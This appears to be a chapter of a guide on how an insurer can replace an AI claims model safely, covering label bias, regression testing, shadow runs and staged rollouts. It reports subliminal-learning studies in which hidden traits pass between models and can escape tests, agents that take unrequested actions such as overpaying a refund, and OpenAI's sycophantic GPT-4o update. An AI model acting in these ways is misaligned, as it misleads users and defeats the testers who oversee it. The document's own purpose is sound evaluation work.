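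Suppose the insurer's old system refuses 100 claims a month as suspected fraud because an unregistered garage did the repair. Ten customers appeal and six win, so the insurer knows that six refusals were wrong and four were right. The other 90 customers gave up, so the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 6 to 96. If their claims were as good as those of the customers who appealed, it would be 60, but people with weak claims probably appeal less often. Experts who reread the files cannot tell which of the 90 refusals were wrong either, because nobody visited the garage after the refusal.

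A new model that learns from the old decisions will refuse these claims too. If the insurer trains it only on claims with known outcomes, the training data will include hardly any from unregistered garages, so the model will have to extrapolate from the other claims. D'Amour says that Ben-Michael and colleagues have developed better methods for evaluating systems under these conditions and have applied them to criminal justice. But no calculation can recover what an investigator would have found at the garage, so any estimate for the 90 silent customers depends on assumptions about them.

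### Traits passed on through unrelated data

The insurer might decide to discard the old decisions and keep only harmless material that the old model wrote, such as summaries and routine letters, to train a new language model. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that even this can pass on a model's traits, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and later studies describe the experiment:

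1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student" model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says owl.

The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible add-on to the weights, a common technique that uses less compute.

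In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the effect came from such add-ons (LoRA is the technique's name) and found no sign of it in Llama 3.1. Feng and colleagues convincingly reject that conclusion, since students whose weights they adjusted in full also acquired the trait strongly from 500,000 sequences. Another of Nief and colleagues' findings matters more to an auditor. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher obsessed with wolves, using a prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen. A test with a different prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait, so the insurer should test with the prompt it will use for real claims.

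Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur even when teacher and student don't share a *base model*, the starting point from which both are trained, though it was usually far weaker. Cloud and colleagues had believed that a shared base model was necessary. Tang and colleagues counted a student as affected if it liked the animal more than every comparison student that had learned from neutral numbers. With the same base model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median increase in the animal's probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. With base models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points, although one student gained 61. Most of the models were very small.

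Two further findings make changing the base model less reassuring. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and not just from its text. Draganov and colleagues, whose work Feng and colleagues summarise, passed preferences between different models through ordinary written answers, after filtering out every visible reference to those preferences. Other researchers later found faint traces of the preferences in that text. The insurer's letters are more like those answers than like strings of numbers.

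Most of these experiments involve simple preferences for an animal, a country or a religion. None shows that a habit such as distrusting certain customers would pass from one claims model to another through the first model's letters. The insurer's new system is more likely to inherit old faults through ordinary copying of labels, which needs no hidden signal. But if a trait does pass on, the insurer may not know what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also come to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, and that these related preferences often increase more than the preference for the favourite itself.

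### Keeping the old system's faults out

The most direct remedy is to make fresh labels by having staff decide a set of past claims again without seeing the old decisions. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 claims take 750 hours, about five months of one person's work. This work is hard to avoid, because bias in labels does not show up in the records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that uncovering it may take a specially designed study. The quality of fresh labels also depends on the people who make them, and staff who have worked beside the old system for years may have come to decide claims the way it does.

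Refusals for suspected fraud need investigation as well as rereading. If the insurer randomly picks 30 of its 100 unregistered-garage refusals each month and spends two hours investigating each, it will use 60 hours a month and have 180 results after six months. If 108 of those refusals turn out to be wrong, the error rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53 to 67%. That is much narrower than the earlier range of 6 to 96%. Getting the same information costs a bank more, because it must lend to some applicants it would have rejected and accept that some will default.

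The insurer could send a random 200 current claims a month to staff, who decide them before the old system does. This would take 50 hours a month and yield 2,400 independent labels in a year, which may be enough for a points table but is very little for training a language model. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 would appear only two or three times among them.

Choosing a different base model adds little work when the insurer is building a new system anyway, though prompts that suited the old model may need rewriting. The change reduces the risk of subliminal learning but does not address copied labels. Researchers can also remove the parts of the training text that carry a trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a method that finds words on which teachers with different biases would diverge and excludes them from training. The insurer could use this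 method only if it knew which bias to look for.

The other remedies depend on records of where the data came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which covers medical data, recommends describing who chose the labels and how they produced them. For each claim, the insurer should record whether the old system decided it, a person decided it after seeing the system's answer, or a person decided it alone. This takes only one extra database field if recording starts on the first day, but nobody can reliably reconstruct the information two years later.

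The insurer cannot learn from these records what went into a model it buys. *Poster* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether one model learned from another's outputs. An auditor puts a set of questions to both models and calculates how strong the evidence is. But the owner of the original model has to supply the questions, so a customer cannot run the test alone. It would have to ask its vendor to state in the contract whether the model learned from another's outputs.

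Inherited faults are much easier to find in a readable replacement. If a points table built from old decisions treats unregistered garages as suspicious, one of its rows will show that. A claims manager can ask where the row came from, check it against the 180 investigated cases and remove it if the cases don't support it.

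## Testing whether the replacement behaves like the old system

The insurer's candidate replacement, whether a points table or another rented model, will decide some claims differently from the old system. The insurer has to find out which ones, and whether the changes are improvements. It could settle most of this by checking the decisions against a written specification, but it has only its policy wording, a prompt that staff have edited for months and an archive of past decisions. Where the policy wording doesn't cover a claim, the old system's behaviour, including its mistakes, has become the rule.

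Suppose the old system has paid £90 for a locksmith whenever a customer lost their keys, although no policy mentions locksmiths and nobody decided that it should. The call centre now tells customers that they are covered, so a replacement that followed the policies exactly would refuse people who had been promised the money.

### Sorting the changes

The insurer can run both systems on the same archived claims and have experts review those where the decisions differ. The experts shouldn't know which system made which decision, since people who have worked with the old system may favour its answers. A change counts as *wanted* if the new system corrects an error, *unwanted* if it introduces one, and *undecided* if the experts disagree or the policy doesn't determine the answer.

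Undecided cases like the locksmith payments come up even in simple work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model in a service that answers questions for contact-centre staff. Three developers independently marked a set of answers. One question asked which benefits a person could claim after voluntary redundancy, and the answer named only some of them. Two developers marked it correct and the third marked it incomplete. The team first tried to penalise only omissions that would cause the customer a problem, but couldn't apply that rule consistently. They settled on a blunter rule, that an answer to a request for a list is wrong if any item is missing.

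Someone with authority over claims needs to rule on the insurer's undecided cases. If that person writes down each ruling, the insurer will gradually build up a specification, which it did not have before.

### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a case that the old system handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. Yan and colleagues, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip from right to wrong. The average score then changes by

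share of positive flips − share of negative flips

The average rises by 3 points if 8% of cases improve and 5% get worse, but also if 3% improve and none get worse. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the average alone which happened.

The insurer's numbers are smaller because its old system is wrong on only 1% of claims, or 100 a month. Say the candidate corrects 60 of those and makes 30 new errors. The error rate falls to 0.7%, but 30 customers a month get a wrong decision that the old system would have got right. A test on 3,000 archived claims would find about 9 of these negative flips, which is so few that the true number could be from 14 to 57 a month.

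A larger test is practical because the experts don't have to read the claims on which both systems agree. Running 30,000 archived claims would produce about 270 clear differences, plus the undecided ones. Reviewing those 270 at 15 minutes each would take the experts about 68 hours. The larger sample would narrow the range for negative flips to about 24 to 37 a month.

Developers can also train a new model to avoid such flips, as Yan and colleagues proposed in the paper that defined the rate. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues trained small add-ons for language models that cut negative flips by 40% on multiple-choice questions and 27% on summaries. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) extends this work to classifiers that must learn new categories. These methods require access to the model's training, so a customer who rents a model can usually only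 measure the flips.

### Item-by-item changes in three GPT upgrades

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what happens to results on individual questions when a customer changes only the model's name. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tasks that check whether a model follows precise instructions. Each model attempted each item 50 times, producing 135,000 answers in total.

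They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if it met two criteria:

1. The difference between the two models' counts of right answers was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. Because testing hundreds of items throws up some differences by luck, they adjusted the threshold to keep the expected share of false findings at 5%.
2. The share of right answers had moved by at least 20 percentage points, or 10 of the 50 runs.

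They then shuffled the answers between the two models at random 1,000 times, repeating the whole analysis each time. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item passed both criteria, so luck explains very little of the results below.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
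| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In six of the nine comparisons, the average rose but between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. Where the average fell, up to 10.7% of items improved. The mathematics figures are the least precise because they come from only 100 problems, so 6.0% is six problems.

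Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. They screened eleven and rejected several well-known ones because the models got too many items always right or always wrong. Their percentages therefore describe items near the limit of what the models can do. Most windscreen claims are much easier, so the insurer should expect fewer flips there and more among its disputed injury claims. The study also covers only one vendor and no real business tasks.

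#### Strict and loose scoring

The instruction tests come with a strict checker and a loose one that ignores certain differences in surface formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under the strict checker but only 0.04 points lower under the loose one, so nearly all of the decline was in exact formatting.

Whether a layout error matters depends on what reads the answer. The insurer's software requires a fixed layout and sends any answer it cannot read to the claims desk, even if the decision is sensible. A programmer might fix this in an afternoon by making the software accept more layouts, but no change to the software would help if the new model had misread the policies. Before rejecting a candidate, the insurer should therefore score its own test twice, once counting layout errors as failures and once judging only the decisions.

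#### Agents that change records

For agents, the insurer also has to compare the records that the old and new systems leave behind. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports the company's own test of 711 office tasks, such as refunds and airline contact changes. Each model did every task five times, and Toloka graded the final contents of a database. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7 to 4.0 points below GPT-5.5, although it had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests.

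Across four comparisons of the two generations, Toloka found 123 cases where the old model succeeded in at least four of five attempts and the new one in at most one. The reverse happened in only 30. In about two-thirds of the 123, the new model did something extra, such as opening a duplicate case, or wrote a wrong value. In one travel cancellation, it correctly worked out a refund of $662 but then paid $697, an error that checking only its reasoning would have missed.

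Toloka runs its own ranking of models, so it has an interest in showing that public rankings are not enough. It collected the GPT-5.5 results in April and May and the GPT-5.6 results in July, and admits that it cannot rule out hidden changes by the provider in between.

### Why one run per case misleads

Language models' answers vary too much between runs to test each claim only once with each system. If the old model gets a claim right 90% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, a single run of each will show a negative flip (old right, new wrong) in 45% of tests (0.9 × 0.5). In 50% of tests, both models will be right or both wrong, so nothing will seem to have changed, and in 5% the new model will look better. A claim that both models get right half the time will show a negative flip in 25% of tests, even though nothing has changed.

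Xu and Wu checked this by drawing one run at random from each set of 50. Of 202 reliable declines, 87 showed up as negative flips, 105 showed no change and 10 looked like improvements. The single runs contained 175 negative flips in total, so only about half of those flips were reliable declines. They also report that the statistical test detected none of their 457 reliable changes when applied to single runs, but this was inevitable because two single answers can never differ significantly.

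In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found much the same with small open models that answered each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, a single run at the least random setting missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it did show were noise. The abstract describes the 25% as the share of unchanged items wrongly flagged, but the counts in the paper put that share at about 5% (83 of roughly 1,570).

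Cacioli suggests that three runs per item may be enough. That probably holds for ranking a whole set of questions, more than half of which the models always got right or always got wrong. But three runs are too few to judge one claim. Even if the old system were right all three times and the new one wrong all three times, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

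Running 3,000 claims 50 times on each of the two systems would take 300,000 requests. It takes fewer requests to run every claim three times on each system, then do 50 fresh runs on each system only for claims where the six answers weren't all the same. If the chance of a particular answer to a claim fell from 90% on the old system to 50% on the replacement, the first six runs would have about a 91% chance of flagging that claim for the fresh runs. If the replacement is a points table, it needs only one run per claim because it always gives the same answer.

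### A working procedure

Verint's procedure and the one that Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, developed at Tursio, a company whose software turns business questions into database queries, have much in common. Adapted to the insurer, they come to roughly this:

1. Collect test claims while the old system still runs. They should include every common type, claims that have caused trouble before, and reworded or invented ones. Run the old system on them several times and store the answers.
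2. List the candidates that meet the limits on cost, privacy and location, and drop any that can't produce the required layout.
3. Run the remaining candidates on the test claims and compare them with the old system. Count wrong decisions and referrals to staff separately.
4. Adapt the prompt where a candidate fails.
5. Rerun all the claims, including those that passed before, and repeat from step 4 until the results are acceptable.
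6. Test the final version on claims that nobody used while adapting the prompt.

Neither procedure includes the last step. Step 1 has to happen before a rented model shuts down, because nobody can collect more of its answers afterwards. Most of the migrations Kim found in public projects happened after the old model had shut down.

Verint needed to replace Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement, in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven candidates passed the company's internal checks. Two then failed to produce the required format, and a third did so only after the team added correctly formatted examples to its prompt. Verint ruled out three more because they were not clearly better than the old model, and another because it was slow. It chose Qwen3-32B for most uses and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the service has to process files. On Verint's internal questions, Qwen3-32B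 had an estimated gain in correct answers of 9.8 points (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2).

Under the written procedure, the team drops a candidate whose correctness has measurably decreased, but it also dropped two that showed no clear difference. Casey and colleagues concede that they may have eliminated some models unnecessarily because their test sets were small. The insurer should decide before the test how large a drop in correctness it will accept, and then collect enough claims to detect a drop of that size.

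#### Checking the judge

Verint used another language model to mark the answers, after testing several marking methods against human judgement. On the internal questions, the best method approved 37 of 40 right answers but also 5 of 14 wrong ones. A ready-made "relevance" score approved wrong answers about as often as right ones.

The team then corrected the results for these errors. If *t* is the share of right answers the judge approves and *f* the share of wrong ones it approves, an approved answer counts as right with probability

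*t* / (*t* + *f*)

With the team's estimates of 0.905 and 0.375, an answer the judge accepts has a 71% chance of being right, and an answer it rejects has a 13% chance. Repeating the calculation many times with slightly different error rates produces an interval that reflects uncertainty about those rates as well as the small number of questions.

The formula treats right and wrong answers as equally likely at the start, although most of the answers that people checked were right. This makes the models look more alike than they are. If one model got 80% right and another 70%, the method would give about 59% and 56%, shrinking a 10-point gap to 3. The models stay in the same order, so Verint's choice is probably sound, but a real decline could look too small to worry about. The method also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which is doubtful here because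 the judge, the old system and two of the candidates were all Claude models.

#### When adapting the prompt helps

Tursio's old prompts passed all of its regression tests with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Many failures occurred because the prompts didn't state rules explicitly. For example, GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date when asked about a trend "over time", which the older model had done without being told. Tripathi and colleagues wrote out the rules, and the prompts grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 then passed all the tests. The first migration took a couple of months, and the company says its procedure has since cut this to a couple of weeks.

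A team at Verint tried five new prompts for Nova 2 Lite, two written by hand and three by automatic tools, and none was clearly better than the prompt written for the old model. One automatic version lowered correctness by about 3 points on a public set of questions. Two others made fewer errors on the internal questions partly by answering "I don't know" more often, in 6 to 8% of cases compared with 2%. An insurer that optimised its prompt for the fewest wrong decisions could end up with a system that refers every difficult case to its staff.

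The two experiences are compatible. Tursio's new model followed instructions more literally, so Tursio had to add missing instructions, while Verint's prompt evidently worked well with its new model. The insurer should therefore start with its existing prompt and change it only to fix failures. Badagi and colleagues warn that a change that helps 90% of cases may harm the other 10%, so step 5 repeats the whole test.

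Tursio's 100% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team revised the prompts until those same tests passed. Both teams were reporting on their own companies' products, and their figures come from tests, not from customers' experience after the switch.

### People who know the old system's weaknesses

A replacement can make fewer errors and still lead to worse decisions when people work alongside it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises the accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she still follows its advice about them without checking.

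In an online game that tested the idea, paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Workers could also ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average, and workers made money only by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares.

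After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI advising the workers, to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it introduced new kinds, they did worse than workers whose Marvin was never updated. Accepting every recommendation at 85% accuracy would still have earned a cent a round, so the loss came from trusting Marvin on the wrong cases.

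The game was artificial, and the workers had 75 rounds to form habits that claims staff form over years. The same thing could still happen at the insurer. Suppose that 80 of the old system's 100 monthly errors involve shared buildings, and reviewers who know this check those claims and correct 70% of the errors in them, leaving 44 errors overall. The new system makes only 70 errors, but 60 of them involve other claims. Reviewers who keep their old habits correct 7 of the 10 errors involving shared buildings, and 63 errors remain overall.

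Bansal and colleagues measure *compatibility* as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. If the old model is 80% accurate and the negative flip rate is 5%, compatibility is 75/80, or 94%. In six tests on crime, credit and hospital data, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although every new model was more accurate than the old one. These were extreme updates, because the old models had learned from 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000.

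They also propose a remedy for anyone who trains their own model, as the insurer would with a points table. Training normally minimises a penalty for errors. They add a second penalty, with an adjustable weight, for errors on cases the old model got right. A small weight improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more. They also tried penalising any departure from the old model's predictions, but this tended to make the new model copy the old one's mistakes too, as training on the old system's decisions would.

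*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty to each user's experience. Its evidence comes from datasets rather than from people at work. In one experiment, each "user" was a group of records with a label such as "husband" or "own child", and the gain ranged from about 4% to 60% across groups.

If the insurer rents the model, it can't change the training, but it can use the negative flips from its comparison to prepare its reviewers. If most of the flips involve burst pipes, it should tell the reviewers so before the switch and show them examples. It could also send all burst-pipe claims to review for the first few months.

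### Shared faults and missing cases

Comparing the two systems exposes a fault only where their decisions differ. The insurer's candidate repeats 40 of the old system's 100 monthly errors, and if both systems make the same wrong decision on a claim, it never reaches the experts. A candidate that matched the old system on every claim would have no negative flips, but it would still refuse honest customers who had used an unregistered garage. To find such faults, the insurer has to check the new system's decisions against investigated cases, regardless of what the old system decided.

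The test claims also limit what the insurer can learn. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that regression tests protect only the current workload. They built another set of 110 questions from hundreds of real workloads, partly by rewording questions and making them less explicit, but too few of the questions combined several database tables. The insurer launched a policy last month, so its archive has no claims under that policy. The insurer can invent some, and differences between the two systems' answers may be revealing, but agreement on an unfamiliar claim is weak evidence that either system is right.

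Archived cases work less well for a system that exchanges messages with customers. If the new system asks for a photograph where the old one asked for a receipt, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. Toloka used a language model to play the customer, and in about a fifth of the 123 strong declines, reviewers noticed that the simulated customer behaved differently with the two systems. In most of those cases the new model failed in the same way in at least four of its five runs, so chance was not the main cause. The insurer can learn whether real customers would send the photograph only from a trial on live claims.

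## Moving over in stages and running both systems

The insurer has to run both systems side by side to learn how the new one will cope with current claims and how customers and staff will respond to its decisions, because tests on archived claims can't show either. It can have the new system decide every claim without acting on those decisions, give it a small share of the real decisions, or hand over one kind of work at a time. In each case, the insurer can keep the old system ready to take the work back.

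### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, the new system receives each real claim as it arrives. The insurer records the new system's answer but acts only on the old system's. If a garage changes its invoice layout and the new system misreads every total, staff can find the fault before it harms any customer.

Hospitals call the same arrangement a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts whether an infant's kidney is swollen because of a blockage. The model had scored 0.90 on earlier data, but on new patients, whose doctors could not see its predictions, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial patients. A test on archived images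 in the old format would not have exposed the problem.

The insurer should record more than the decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also checking how quickly the model answers, which data are missing, and how often a patient is of a type the model cannot handle. For the insurer, such cases would include claims under the policy it launched last month. A shadow run also gives a language model few clues that it is being tested, provided the insurer uses the same prompt that it will use later.

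A shadow run cannot show how people react to the new system's decisions, because nobody receives them. The insurer can count the claims the system would refer to staff and read the refusal letters it would send, but it cannot learn whether staff would read those claims carefully or how many confused customers would phone. *TRIAGE* makes the same distinction for hospitals, where a silent run can detect a change in the patient population, but only a trial that shows doctors the predictions can measure alert fatigue or automation bias.

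Running both systems side by side has the same problem with multi-step claims as testing on archived claims. The customer answers only the old system's question, so the insurer can fairly compare the two systems only on the first step.

### Staged rollouts

In a *staged rollout*, the new system decides a small share of real claims, and the insurer gradually raises the share as long as results stay good. This shows how customers and staff respond, and it limits the damage if they respond badly.

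A small stage can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000 and the new system decides 5% of claims for a month, or 500 claims, the chance that the fault occurs at all is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. At 25% of claims, or 2,500, the chance rises to 92%. A month at 5% with no sign of a fault is therefore a good reason to move to 25%, but a weak reason to go straight to 100%.

The insurer should choose the claims for the new system at random. If the claims desk picks them, it will probably pick easy ones, and the new system will look better than it is. Randomizing claim by claim is not always practical, because staff in one office may find it confusing to work with two systems. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery*, a proposal for heart surgery, suggests a stepped-wedge study for its last stage, in which whole departments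 switch one after another, usually in random order, until all have switched.

Switching whole offices makes the trial less informative, because claims from one office resemble each other. In a simple comparison of offices, the number of claims needed grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of claims per office and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 200 claims per office and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the insurer needs three times as many claims.

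### How long a trial must last

The length of a trial depends mostly on how small a difference the insurer wants to detect. If the old system's error rate is *p*₁ and the new one's is *p*₂, each system has to decide about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

claims. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its *power*), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The old system is wrong on 1% of claims. If each system decides 5,000 claims a month, and experts take 15 minutes to check each decision, the trial looks like this:

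| New system's error rate | Claims per system | Duration | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2,100 | 2 weeks | 1,050 hours |
| 0.7% | 14,700 | 3 months | 7,350 hours |
| 0.8% | 35,000 | 7 months | 17,500 hours |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the size of the trial, because the formula squares that difference. The seven-month estimate is also based on the new system already deciding half of all claims. If it decides only a tenth, it needs to decide about 17,700 claims, even with many more from the old system for comparison. At 1,000 a month, that takes about a year and a half, which is longer than some rented models stay available.

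Expert time is the bigger obstacle, since 17,500 hours is about ten years of one person's work. A shadow run avoids most of it, because both systems decide the same claims and, as with the archive, the experts read only the differences. The candidate from the archive test corrects 60 errors in every 10,000 claims and makes 30 new ones, for an error rate of 0.7%. If *b* is the share corrected and *c* the share newly wrong, the number of claims needed is about

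7.85 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)² = 7.85 × 0.009 / 0.003² ≈ 7,850

The insurer receives that many in 24 days. They would contain about 70 clear differences, which experts could read in 18 hours, plus the undecided ones. The live trial would need three months and 7,350 hours to detect the same improvement.

It therefore makes sense to measure errors in the shadow run and use the live trial to measure customers' reactions, which the insurer can often count automatically. If 4% of customers complain about the old system's decisions, the trial needs about 6,700 claims per system to detect a rise to 5% under the new one. Collecting those claims takes six weeks, plus the time customers take to complain.

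Managers will want to look at the figures every week. If they test for a difference ten times as the data come in and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 19%. The insurer should set the trial's length in advance and end it early only for harm, under a rule also written in advance. That rule might end the trial after one wrongful refusal of urgent surgery.

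### Comparing models on what actually happened

Banks often have a better measure than expert opinion, because they eventually learn whether a borrower repaid. In 2011, US supervisors, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC 2011), recommended *parallel outcomes analysis*, in which a bank tests the forecasts of both the original model and the adjusted one against what happened. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more changes, or a complete redesign, before it replaces the original.

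For the same 10,000 loans, a bank's old model might forecast 300 defaults and its new one 240. If 250 borrowers have defaulted a year later, the new model's total is closer. The bank also has to check whether each model rated the borrowers who defaulted as risky. If 90 of them were among the 1,000 borrowers the old model rated riskiest, and 120 were among the new model's riskiest 1,000, the new model is also better at ranking borrowers. The OCC recommends several tests because a model can rank borrowers well but forecast totals badly. Neither of the two tests in this example covers applicants the bank rejected.

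Outcomes can take years to arrive, so OCC advises banks to start early-warning measures soon after introducing a model, but not to treat them as substitutes for the full comparison. A bank might count missed first payments. The insurer could count successful appeals and overpayments later recovered. OCC also wants banks to track how often staff override a model and whether the overrides improve the results, because frequent, successful overrides suggest that the model needs revision.

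The supervisors replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but no longer describes testing an old and a new model in parallel. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves the controls for these systems to each bank's own risk management. Its principles apply to other AI models. The guidance would probably cover a bank's statistically fitted points table, but it would not cover a rented language model.

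The new text is also explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices. KPMG (2026) reports that supervisors plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. A bank that replaces a language model can still use the 2011 method, but it will often lack the outcomes the method requires, because no event comparable to a loan default shows that a summary was misleading.

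### An update that passed its live test

A live trial can also measure the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

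OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company launched a new version of its model even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Offline tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users received the new version while the others kept the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. The company chose to rely on these results over the testers' impressions, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy.

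By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, which reduced the worst effects, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI believes the behaviour came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B tests also used such ratings as a measure of success, so the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to earn approval. The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged its new system by customer satisfaction, since a system that paid every claim would score well.

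OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises come from OpenAI's account of its own mistake, which gives no figures from the A/B test. The dates do show the value of being able to return to the old version. OpenAI still had that version and controlled the servers, so it could undo the update within days. A customer who rents the model could have done so only if the vendor still offered the old version.

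### Replacing one function at a time

An organisation can also move work to the new system function by function. Fowler (2024), in *Strangler Fig*, named this approach after a vine that grows around a tree and may eventually replace it. The new software runs beside the old system, often starting with a new feature, and takes over more of the old functions until nothing depends on the original.

The insurer might first use the new system to copy dates and amounts from letters, then to decide windscreen claims, and only later to decide injury claims. Each step is small enough to test and undo, and the insurer gets some benefit from the first step before the last is finished. Fowler argues that building an exact copy of a whole system usually fails, because nobody knows all of its behaviour and much of that behaviour is unwanted. He bases this on his experience as a software developer, not on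 a measured failure rate, but the insurer's locksmith payments fit his argument well.

The method needs places where the old system can be divided, which Fowler calls *seams*. Older systems rarely have clean ones, and a language model may be even harder to divide. If a single prompt tells the model to read the claim, decide it and write the letter, removing one task from the prompt may change how the model does the other two. The insurer may do better to divide the work by type of claim and leave the old prompt unchanged. It then needs a router, a short program that sends each claim to the right system. Microsoft (2025) demonstrates a simple one that chooses between an old and a new service based on the first characters of the customer's number.

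Fowler concedes that people dislike paying for such temporary software, but thinks the lower risk is worth the cost. Gradual replacement hides how hard the remaining work will be. For example, if the new system handles windscreen claims well for six months, that is little evidence that it can handle disputed injuries.

### Knight Capital's failed update

Keeping the old system ready for a return can be risky. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 partly because old code was still there to run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

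Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would start on 1 August. The programmers activated the new function with a switch that orders could carry, which had formerly activated Power Peg, and they meant to delete the old Power Peg code. From 27 July a technician installed the new code a few servers at a time but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

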